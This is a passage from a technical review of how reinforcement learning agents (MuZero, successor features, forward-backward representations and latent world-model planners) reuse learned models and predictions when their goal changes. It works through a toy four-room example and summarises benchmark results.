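If the goal changes to water and the user gives the agent a picture of the water room, the encoder maps it to the same latent state as the closet, so both doors appear to lead to the goal. The designer could instead train a new reward predictor on the old latent states. But each door gives a reward of 1 in half the buildings and 0 in the other half, and the latent states don't distinguish the two kinds of building, so the best prediction for either door is 0.5.

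The planner can therefore do no better than choose a door at random. A random choice is worth 0.5 from the storeroom and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the hall, compared with 1 and 0.9 for an agent that distinguishes the colours. Searching for longer doesn't help; the agent has to learn a new encoding of the storeroom, even though it may have walked past the blue door many times.

### How accurate is MuZero's model?

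Real agents only approximate value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout. For many states and action sequences, they added up the discounted rewards that the learned model predicted and compared the totals with those from the real environment.

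They first evaluated each agent's behaviour policy, which had collected its training data. The error was close to 0 for short action sequences but grew with length, even within the number of steps the model was run forward in training (ten, or five in Breakout). They then tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the error was larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose.

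Models saved early in training also gave inaccurate values for policies the same agent learned later. This was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less so in Breakout. Such errors limit planning, because an agent is unlikely to find a better policy if its model wrongly predicts that the policy will do badly.

The way MuZero searches partly hides these errors. At each step of a simulated trajectory, the search takes the action with the highest value of

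Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Here z is the latent state, Q is the estimated action value, N(z, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a in z, N(z) is the total over all actions, and c changes slowly. The policy prior π is the probability the policy network gives the action. Before the search has tried either action, one with a prior of 0.9 gets a bonus 90 times as large as one with a prior of 0.01. The search therefore mostly follows familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

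To test the model without this help, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network's estimates with random trajectories simulated in the model. In Cart Pole, the search worked to some degree, but much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the learned prior, planning improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

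The reward stayed the same in all these tests. A new goal would often require actions that the old policy rarely took, so the same inaccuracies would probably matter more. But the results don't establish that MuZero's loss made it discard information, because the agents also had less data about unlikely actions, which would be a problem for any learned model. He and colleagues didn't train agents with a reconstruction loss for comparison, although they suggest that richer training signals may generalise better when data is scarce.

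### Do the model and the values separate?

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for more capable agents. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, among others, pictures an agent whose world model learns mostly by self-supervision, predicting its own inputs without labels or rewards. A value function then assigns values to the model's latent variables, and rewards adjust those values. If this is right, an agent whose goal changes from apples to water can keep its concept of water and give it a new value.

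One objection is that the value may be another output of the neural network that makes the predictions, so errors in the value would change the latent states they share. Designers can control this by choosing where gradients stop. Ni and colleagues describe phased training, in which the encoder learns only from prediction losses, and end-to-end training, in which the value function can also change it. They also note that in many older model-based agents, the value function doesn't share its latent states with the world model. In such an agent, the value network could drop the door colours while the world model kept them.

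Other researchers expect training on reward to erode any knowledge the agent doesn't need to earn that reward. In one thought experiment, the first player in a modified game of Othello can win by pressing a button. The best agent presses the button and needs to know nothing else about the game. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they give perfect moves for the positions they cover without representing any general concepts of chess. On this view, an agent could lose even a good built-in world model, because further training on reward alone does nothing to preserve the parts it doesn't use.

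The reply to these arguments is that they describe perfectly optimised agents, and developers usually stop training long before an agent is perfect. Many different networks can also produce the same best policy, and some of them use a detailed world model. The initial network and the way training changes it determine which one results. Someone who expects training to discard information can accept that a large pretrained model would keep most of its knowledge, and still expect a small, fast model trained to copy its behaviour for one job to lose some. Both sides can also agree that adding a loss for reconstructing observations would preserve much of the information. They disagree mainly about how strong the pressure to discard it is without that loss. Guei and colleagues' results suggest that the pressure is weak in small game-playing networks, but they didn't test what happens to knowledge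 that a network already has.

Even a self-supervised model depends on the goal, because the goal affects which data the agent collects. Suppose the apple agent picks a random action one time in ten and otherwise takes the best one. It goes right from the hall on one visit in 20, and opens one of the two doors on one storeroom visit in 15. Allowing for repeat visits, it opens a door in about one episode in 290, or 35 times in 10,000 episodes. With so few examples, the model's predictions about the doors may be poor even with a reconstruction loss. The agent may then avoid plans that go through the doors, which keeps the data scarce.

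Separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the data would require two agents with the same data and planner, where reward gradients reach the latent state in only one. *CausalDreamer* (2026) comes close to this design because its models share training data, image encoding and planner, and differ only in the dynamics model. But it compares a pretrained world model with a version that divides the latent state into groups, some relevant to the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reward gradients. Tamassia and colleagues found that Dreamer usually failed to adapt when the goal moved, but their variant differed from Dreamer both in how it predicted rewards and in the labels it could receive. Dreamer had also failed to learn the original goal reliably in two of the five environments, so its failures there can't be attributed to forgetting.

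## Can predictions be stored so that a new reward can be applied to them?

A model-based agent has to plan again whenever its goal changes. It could avoid this by storing long-run predictions, such as how often and how soon it will enter each room if it behaves in a certain way. To find its values for a new reward, it would multiply each room's prediction by the new reward there and add up the results.

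### The successor representation and successor features

Peter Dayan introduced a prediction of this kind, the successor representation, in 1993. For a policy π, it gives the expected discounted number of times the agent will enter each state s′ after taking action a in state s:

M_π(s, a, s′) = E[ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ · 1(s₂ = s′) + γ² · 1(s₃ = s′) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent enters, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the original four-room building, the best policy for the apple goes left from the hall and back from the storeroom. With γ = 0.9, this policy has the following successor representation:

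| Room and action | Hall | Storeroom | Apple room | Water room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Storeroom, open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Storeroom, back | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that goes right enters the storeroom immediately, the hall one step later and the apple room one step after that. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the entries of M_π for these rooms are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If r(s′) is the reward for entering s′, the action value Q_π(s, a) is the sum of M_π(s, a, s′) · r(s′) over all states s′. When entering the apple room gives a reward of 1 and entering any other room gives 0, the action values are the apple room's column of M_π.

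A table with a column for every state is impractical for an agent that sees camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe each step by a short list of numbers, its features φ, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, φ · w. The action value is then

Q_π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ_π(s, a) · w

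The weights w are the same at every step, so they factor out of the expectation. The successor features ψ_π, which are the expected discounted sums of the features, depend on the dynamics and the policy, while w describes the goal. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal for which the worth of food and water changes with hunger and thirst.

An agent can learn both the successor features and the reward weights from experience. Each successor feature is a general value function of the kind that Graves and colleagues used for affordances, with the corresponding feature as its cumulant. Any method for learning values can therefore train it. The agent can estimate the weights by regressing the rewards it observes on the features.

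In the building, let the features be (apple, water), where each feature is 1 when the agent enters the corresponding room and 0 otherwise. The successor features are then the last two columns of the table. Unlike the apple values, they distinguish a door that leads to water from one that leads to a pit, because "open" has successor features (0, 1) here but would have (0, 0) if the door led to a pit. An agent that has only earned rewards for apples can therefore store the fact that the door leads to water, as long as water is one of its features.

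### How the old policy affects the predictions

Suppose the goal changes to water, so that w = (0, 1). In the storeroom, "open" now scores 1 and "back" scores 0, so the agent opens the door. But in the hall, "left" and "right" both score 0. Going right would be worth 0.9 if the agent then opened the door, but the stored prediction is based on the agent turning back for the apple, as it always did. The agent therefore has no reason to go right, even though it has stored that opening the door leads to water. Its predictions don't depend on the old reward itself, but they do depend on the policy it learned from that reward.

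Barreto and colleagues' answer is to store successor features for several policies. When the goal changes, the agent scores every action under every stored policy i with the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ_i(s, a) · w

They call this generalised policy improvement. Adding a policy that the agent once learned for water fixes the problem in the hall:

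| Room and action | Features under the apple policy | Features under the water policy | Best score for water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Hall, right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| Storeroom, open | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Storeroom, back | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 |

The resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state if the predictions are exact. If the predicted values are wrong by up to ε, it falls short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

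The combined policy can also do better than every stored policy. Suppose entering either the apple room or the water room now gives a reward of −1, so w = (−1, −1). Starting from the hall, the apple policy gets a return of −1 and the water policy gets −0.9. The combined policy goes right from the hall into the storeroom and then back again, because the best available score in each place is −0.81 and belongs to that move. It keeps walking between the hall and the storeroom forever, so its return is 0, which is higher than that of either stored policy.

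How close this gets to the best possible policy depends on the stored goals. Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and w_j are the weights of the goals for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. An agent is therefore sure to do well if it has already solved a similar enough task. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and exact predictions, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 in the building takes a stored goal whose weights are within 0.005 of the new ones. For an agent with only the apple policy, the bound for the water goal is about 28, although no value in the building exceeds 1.

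In one of their experiments, an agent collected three kinds of objects on its way through four rooms. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. An agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in another way. That method earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

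In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on four of 12 targets and also improved at reaching the other eight. However, the designers had supplied the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so the arm already had features that could express the test goals. The experiment therefore tested whether the arm could reuse its behaviour, but left open whether it could discover useful features for future goals itself.

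Stored predictions are harder to reuse when the dynamics change. If the door jams, a planner corrects one transition and recomputes its values, but an agent with successor features has to relearn every prediction that depended on going through the door. Psychologists have used this difference to study what people store.

### One network for many goals

An agent with many possible goals can't keep a separate network for each one. Universal successor features (Borsa et al., 2018) use a single network that takes the goal as an input, in the form of a task vector z. The network ψ(s, a, z) predicts the features for a policy π_z that takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. Training uses many random values of z. In the building, the network would learn the apple policy at z = (1, 0), the water policy at z = (0, 1), and policies for other combinations of weights.

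*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes how such an agent handles a new reward. The agent takes a sample of states with their rewards, finds the weights that best reproduce those rewards from the features, and uses those weights as z. The resulting policy is optimal if the predictions are exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

The designer still has to supply the features or a separate method for learning them. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed this requirement with forward-backward (FB) representations. A forward network F and a backward network B each produce d numbers, and their product approximates the successor representation of π_z:

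M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, and π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Loosely, F describes the future of a state and B describes the ways to reach a state.

Training needs recorded transitions but no rewards. For a transition from s to s′ through action a, the algorithm draws a random z and an unrelated state s⁺ from the data. In the version that Touati and colleagues used, it then adjusts F and B to reduce the average of

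( F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z) · B̄(s⁺) )² − 2 F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

where F̄ and B̄ are slowly updated copies of the two networks. The last term raises the prediction for s′, the state that the agent actually reached. The squared term pulls the prediction for s⁺ towards γ times the prediction one step later.

To turn a new reward r into a task vector z_r, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over the data. The value of taking action a in state s and then following π_z is the sum of M_z(s, a, s′) · r(s′) over all states s′, which equals F(s, a, z) · z_r if the approximation is exact. When the agent sets z = z_r, its policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is the policy's own action value. These values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

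If the goal is to reach one known state, the agent can use B(goal) as its task vector. To also avoid certain states, it can subtract a multiple of their B vectors.

### Which rewards does a finite representation lose?

A task vector with d numbers can't distinguish all possible rewards. Touati and colleagues point out that universal successor features and FB are both exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. Touati and Ollivier write that "any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0".

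Suppose B is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for the apple room, (0, 1) for the water room and (0, 0) for the hall and the storeroom. If the agent should now go to the storeroom, its task vector is (0, 0) and every action scores 0. If the designer adds a small penalty for every step, the agent's scores include it only for steps into the apple room or the water room. Walking back and forth without entering either room is not penalized, while finishing the errand scores slightly lower than before.

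*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which means infinitely many in a continuous environment. It also shows that with fewer dimensions, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values.

Defenders of these methods reply that a reward needn't fit the features exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) gives guarantees even for rewards that aren't weighted sums of the features. For example, if the best weighted sum is off by at most 0.01 at every step, the value of any policy is off by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.1 with γ = 0.9. This guarantee helps when the fit is close, but for the storeroom goal above, the error is 1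 in the storeroom, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

A few well-chosen features can also serve many goals. Touati and colleagues give the example of n states arranged in a ring, where the agent can step left or right. The sine and cosine of the agent's angle on the ring are enough for it to reach any state, because a weighted sum of the two can peak at any angle. An agent in a two-dimensional maze can't reach arbitrary goals with its coordinates (x, y) as features. The coordinates describe its position completely, but a weighted sum ax + by only increases in one direction, so it can't peak at a goal in the middle of the maze. Features from an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the state, also failed in their maze experiments. A latent state can therefore contain all the information needed for a new goal and still be unsuitable for successor features.

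Touati and colleagues also argue that long-run predictions are easier to compress than single-step predictions. In a physical system, the next state is almost the same as the current one, so a single-step model has to distinguish nearly all states. Over longer periods, the starting state usually matters less, so fewer numbers are enough to represent the predictions.

If the designer roughly knows the future goals, B can take as input only the part of the state those goals depend on. Touati and Ollivier did this for the game Ms. Pacman, giving B only the player's position. The agent could then pursue any reward that depended only on position, but no others. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that designers who know how likely different tasks are should optimise the features for those tasks, and that there is no reason to expect FB features to be optimal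 for them.

Some goals, such as fetching apples and water equally often, aren't expected sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends FB to more general goals. According to the paper, even exact FB representations may fail to recover an optimal policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

### Benchmark results

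Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built on ten kinds of basic features. They tested the methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments, including a maze and a four-legged robot, using three datasets collected without task rewards. Each agent learned from a dataset and then received 10,000 samples of the reward or, in the maze, the goal itself. They reported each agent's score as a percentage of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained on the same data with the task's rewards.

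FB averaged 81% overall and 85% on its best dataset. Successor features built on eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian, which generalise the sines and cosines on the ring, averaged 74%. The other features gave inconsistent results. One reward-free training run can therefore come fairly close to separate training for each task, at least in these small, deterministic environments.

Researchers now call such agents behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model that gives near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no extra computation. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) includes successor features, FB and TD-JEPA in this line of work. TD-JEPA, a 2025 method, learns to predict long-run latent states under many policies. According to the same paper, researchers have since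 scaled these models to control humanoid robots.

Zheng and colleagues question whether FB training reliably finds the right answer. The forward network determines the policy, which in turn determines what the forward network should predict, so the training target keeps changing. The standard proof that value learning converges doesn't apply. In a test with three states and three actions, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

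One-step FB, proposed in the same paper, learns predictions only for the policy that collected the data. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value for the new reward. In the same small test, one-step FB's errors became negligible within 40,000 steps, although it had an easier target, a single fixed policy.

Whether the problem in the hall returns depends on which policy collected the data. If the old policy chose at random between the two actions in each room, its successor features would be (1, 0) for "left", (0.254, 0.564) for "right", (0, 1) for "open" and (0.564, 0.254) for "back". The agent can use these numbers to choose the best action for either apples or water, because a random policy sometimes does what each goal requires. But it can still choose wrongly if both have value. If an apple is worth 0.8 and water is worth 1, "left" scores 0.8 and "right" scores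 0.767, so the agent takes the apple, although the best policy would get 0.9 by fetching the water.

Zheng and colleagues tested the methods on ten sets of tasks. They implemented every method themselves, because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The table gives average scores for five of the sets. Scores are comparable only within a row. The ICVF and HILP methods explicitly learn distances to goals.

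| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | TD-JEPA | ICVF | HILP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 316 | 619 | 393 |
| Running "cheetah" | 271 | 378 | 185 | 187 | 116 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 461 | 546 | 352 |
| Ant robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 14 | 23 | 34 |
| Arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 30 |

Across all ten sets, one-step FB's score was on average 1.4 times FB's, and the method was best or close to best on five. So a representation of one exploratory policy can be more useful than an imperfectly trained representation of many policies. No method was best on every set, and HILP did far better than either version of FB at moving the cube. So FB's lead in the 2022 tests doesn't hold for every set of tasks or against every competing method.

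### Predicting only what an action changes

Successor features also include outcomes that are the same whatever the agent does. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) removes these by storing how each action's predicted features differ from the average over all available actions. In the hall, under the random policy above, the average is (0.627, 0.282), so going left is stored as (0.373, −0.282) and going right as (−0.373, 0.282). Applying the weights for apples or water gives the same choice as before, because subtracting the same average from both actions doesn't change which one scores higher.

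To train the model, Chen and colleagues copy a simulator once for each possible first action. Every copy then uses the same random events and the same later actions. Anything the first action doesn't affect is identical in all the copies and cancels out before it reaches the network.

They tested this in four simulated environments, with three or five possible first actions. They mixed each observation with 64 random signals that the agent couldn't influence. The rewards were random weighted sums of the original observations. They trained comparison models to predict values directly from a state and a reward, using 32 of these rewards, and evaluated every model on 16 held-out rewards. The quotient model, the world model and the successor features learned their representations without any rewards. The table shows how often each model picked the best first action for the held-out rewards.

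| Environment | Chance | Quotient model | World model | Successor features | Direct value prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 33% | 99.98% | 25% | 42% | 99% |
| Reacher | 20% | 96% | 26% | 35% | 85% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64% | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| Walker | 20% | 31% | 30% | 27% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues warn that this accuracy concerns only the first action, for an unseen linear reward, when all later actions are random. Each trial lasted 12 steps. The results don't measure performance on the environments' usual tasks or success at long-term control, so an agent with 96% accuracy on Reacher may still be poor at moving the arm to a target.

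The strong results for direct value prediction also show that held-out rewards can be an easy test. The original observations have at most 24 dimensions, so the exact values for 24 independent reward directions determine the values for every other weighted sum, as Chen and colleagues prove. A model trained on 32 directions can therefore do well on the held-out ones without learning a separate representation of the effects of actions.

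The random signals suit the quotient model especially well because its training cancels them exactly. This training requires returning the environment to the same state and repeating the same random events, which is usually impossible with a physical robot. The model also discards information that may matter later. For example, if the agent gains a new action, that action may affect something that no earlier action affected.

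### Missing data and unknown rewards

All these methods depend on what the training data contain, and an apple-fetching agent's records include few opened doors. FB training adds to this problem because its loss averages over the states in the data, so a large error about a rarely visited room barely changes the loss. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that no such method will work for tasks that differ too much from the recorded behaviour. On one of their datasets, even TD3 trained with the task's rewards did badly with the four-legged robot, so the data were probably the cause.

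A designer can respond by collecting more varied data. Touati and Ollivier had the agent follow policies for random task vectors during training, so that it acted as if it had many different goals. This may take the apple agent through the storeroom door more often, but only once its representation assigns some value to what is behind the door. Touati and Ollivier state that their method doesn't solve exploration and assumes that a good exploration strategy is available.

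The agent also needs to find out what the new reward is. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* identifies full knowledge of the reward function at test time as the main assumption of this approach. If a user only rates what the agent does, the agent has no set of labelled states from which to compute z.

In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) propose that the agent use its stored policies to look for the reward. The agent has to balance trying policies that may reveal more about the reward against following the one that looks best so far. In the building, it could try the apple policy, receive nothing, and then try the water policy.

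## Does planning with a learned model work for goals it was not trained on?

Successor features and forward-backward methods store predictions that depend on particular policies. A planner can instead store only what each action leads to, but it has to search for a good sequence of actions once it is given a goal. The search needs a measure of which sequences bring the planner closer to that goal.

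### Changing only the score

Many current planners take the goal as an image. *When to Refine* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. An encoder turns the current image into a latent state z₀ and the goal image into a latent state z_g. For a candidate sequence of H actions, a predictor p computes the latent states that should follow, and each prediction becomes the input for the next one:

ẑ₁ = p(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = p(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on up to ẑ_H

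The agent scores each action sequence by ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal. It then takes the first one or few actions of the sequence with the smallest distance, observes the result, and plans again.

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its planner can't try every sequence of actions. A common solution, the cross-entropy method, draws many sequences at random, keeps the best-scoring ones, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. After several rounds, it returns the mean of the final distribution.

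If the goal changes from apples to water, the user supplies a different picture. This changes z_g but not the encoder, the predictor or the search procedure. Planning then works only if the latent states distinguish the new goal from other outcomes.

Researchers had reused learned models for new goals before this approach became common. In 2020, Sekar and colleagues introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that explores without rewards by seeking situations where several predictors disagree. It then learns how to earn a new reward by training inside the resulting model. In 2021, Anand and colleagues added self-supervised prediction to MuZero and tested the agent separately on new levels and new tasks. Combining planning, self-supervision and varied training levels greatly improved performance on unseen levels of Procgen games, where the goal of each game stays the same, but helped less consistently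 on new robot-arm tasks.

### Six methods and a doorway

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner with five methods that don't plan. It uses 23 datasets of recorded movements, without rewards, from two simulated navigation environments.

Four of the methods learn goal-conditioned policies. GCBC imitates the actions that led from one recorded state to a later one. GCIQL learns values for reaching goals, HIQL adds a second policy that picks subgoals, and CRL learns which states can follow which others. The fifth method, HILP, learns a latent space in which distances match the number of steps between situations, and a policy that can move in any direction through it. The planner, PLDM, learns only an encoder and a predictor. It chooses actions by minimizing the distance to the goal, summed over all the predicted steps.

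The first environment has two rooms connected by one door. The agent is a point that must reach a random place in the other room within 200 steps. In the good dataset, about 35% of trajectories go through the door. In another dataset of the same size (3 million steps), every trajectory stays in one room. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Method | Good data | No trajectories through the door |
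| --- | --- | --- |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |

The planner came last with good data. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from good trajectories because it uses them only to learn the dynamics. When no training trajectory crossed between the two rooms, the planner came second, but far behind HILP, and its lead over HIQL is uncertain because HIQL's results varied a lot between runs. Learning the dynamics therefore didn't reliably get the agent through the door. Sobal and colleagues think the structure of HILP's latent space lets it join trajectories from the two rooms.

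The planner did better when the data were poor in other ways. With only a few thousand recorded steps, it succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method. The goal-conditioned policies failed when the recordings were only 16 steps long. The longest routes take about 90 steps, and these policies train only on goals from the same recording, so they never train on distant ones. The planner and HILP did better with short recordings and with recordings of completely random movement.

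### From reaching to avoiding

Sobal and colleagues then gave the agent a different kind of goal. It had to stay away for 100 steps from a second agent that chased it along the shortest path. They changed the sign of the planner's cost so that the planner looked for actions that took the agent as far as possible from the chaser's position. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement in latent space. Neither method received further training. They left out the goal-conditioned policies, which can aim for a state but cannot be told to avoid one.

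The planner escaped more often than HILP and ended up further from the chaser, even though HILP had been better at reaching goals after training on the same good dataset (100% success versus 79.6%). This is good evidence that what the planner learned can be separated from its goal, but it covers only one new objective, which uses the same distance as the old one. Running away may also require less foresight than finding a door.

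The second environment consisted of small mazes. The agents trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, always with a million steps of data, and then had to reach goals in new layouts. The planner did best, even after training on only five. The other methods did worse as the new mazes became less like the training ones, although every method succeeded at least 97% of the time when the maze stayed the same. The agents saw each maze from above, so the planner could apply the same rules of movement to a new layout.

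Planning took about 13 seconds per episode in the two-room environment, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. Sobal and colleagues caution that their results come from simple navigation and may not hold for physical robots.

### Planning with pretrained vision

Later systems often take their encoder from a vision model trained on large collections of images or video. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) froze such an encoder and trained only a predictor, using recorded actions without rewards. They then gave the planner random goal images without retraining either part.

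It reached between 90% and 98% of the goals in four simulated environments: two kinds of maze, a robot arm, and PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. DreamerV3, trained on the same data without rewards and combined with a planner, reached every goal in the mazes but only 30% of those in PushT.

Planning was harder when the environment changed as well as the goal. Zhou and colleagues' planner succeeded 82% of the time when walls and doors were in new places, but only 34% of the time when objects had new shapes, though 34% was still the best result of any model they tested. The predictor was trained on only four shapes, too few to learn how a different one would move when pushed.

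The form of the latent state also mattered. The main system keeps a separate vector for each small patch of the image. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these with a single vector from a model of the same family, success in PushT fell from 90% to 44%. They think the single vector loses details about where objects are. This suggests that a broadly trained encoder can still leave out information that a particular goal requires.

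*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the method to real robot arms. It first trained an encoder on video without action labels, then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards and no labels for the task or its success. It tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The comparison system, Octo, is a goal-conditioned policy trained by imitation on far more robot data.

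| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The laboratories, object arrangements and goal images were new, but the kinds of task may have been familiar. The training videos showed people operating the same type of arm on a table and probably included a lot of grasping and placing. The results are therefore clearer evidence of transfer to new instances of familiar tasks than to new kinds of goal.

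For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied two intermediate images, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner used the first image as its goal for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal image for four. In at least one of the laboratories, it planned only one action ahead. The images therefore provided much of the plan, and the planner used the model to find the actions that led from one image to the next.

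Since then, success rates on standard simulated tasks have risen further. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and predictor together instead of using a frozen encoder. They added losses that tie the latent states to the robot's actions and to physical positions and movements. Their planner reached 100% of its goal images in a two-room task, 98% in PushT and 87% in a task with a cube. Here too, the goals were new images within environments the model had trained on.

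### When the goal is far away

A planner can choose badly even when its model predicts perfectly, because states that are close in latent space may be many actions apart. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) makes the same point about its own planner, which gets closer to the goal only if a lower latent distance reflects real progress.

Suppose the water room and the apple room in the original four-room building look alike, so the encoder places them close together. Let each latent state be one number: 0 for the water room, 1 for the apple room, 3 for the hall and 5 for the storeroom. The agent is in the hall, and its goal is water. If it looks one step ahead, it predicts that going left leads to the apple room, at a distance of 1 from the goal, and going right leads to the storeroom, at a distance of 5. It goes left and ends the episode with an apple,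 although its predictions were correct. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds that going right and then opening the door brings the distance to 0.

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) gives a case in which the planner never moves the agent, even though every prediction is exact and every search finds the best action sequence under the planner's objective. The agent reaches the goal when the same planner aims instead at a series of nearby waypoints along a route the agent can follow.

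Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planning on a simulated robot arm. They first replaced the learned model with the real simulator to eliminate prediction errors. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each action sequence by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. Planning with a learned model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps.

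They then had the learned model complete whole tasks, which take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Its encoder was frozen, and its predictor had trained on 13 of the 16 tasks. Some planners received a new camera image after every step, while others relied on the model's predictions after the first image.

| Target | Steps planned ahead | New images | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished task | 5 | No | 23% |
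| Finished task | 5 | Yes | 30% |
| Finished task | 30 | No | 36% |
| Finished task | 30 | Yes | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | Yes | 76% |

Nearby subgoals helped most. In an earlier test, the same kind of subgoals led to success in under 1% of episodes when the predictor was untrained, so success depended on the learned dynamics. But the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode. A new goal may have no such solution to copy, and Alrasheed and colleagues regard finding subgoals without one as an open problem.

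When a planner looks further ahead, errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially. With four actions to choose from, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and about a trillion of twenty. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tries to reduce both problems by planning at several timescales.

In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments, accumulated error mattered less than one might expect. A predictor trained to run five steps forward could still distinguish an expert's actions from random ones thirty steps ahead, provided it simulated all thirty steps. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions, but it couldn't guide a five-step planner towards more distant targets. This result is a reason for caution about efforts such as *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains larger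 predictors on data from many kinds of robot. A larger model doesn't by itself correct a score that is inaccurate for distant goals, though it may transfer better in other ways.

More realistic predictions don't guarantee better control either. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict both video and touch. Genie Envisioner scored 0.46 on one measure of similarity to the real touch signals but succeeded at plugging in a cable 0% of the time, while Vidar scored 0.28 and succeeded 70% of the time. These systems used separately trained networks to turn predictions into actions, which may account for part of the difference.

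### What the data did not cover

A frozen model can't fill the gaps in its data during planning, so the planner may have to rely on predictions that are little better than guesses. The planner may also choose a bad plan because the model wrongly predicts that the plan will succeed.

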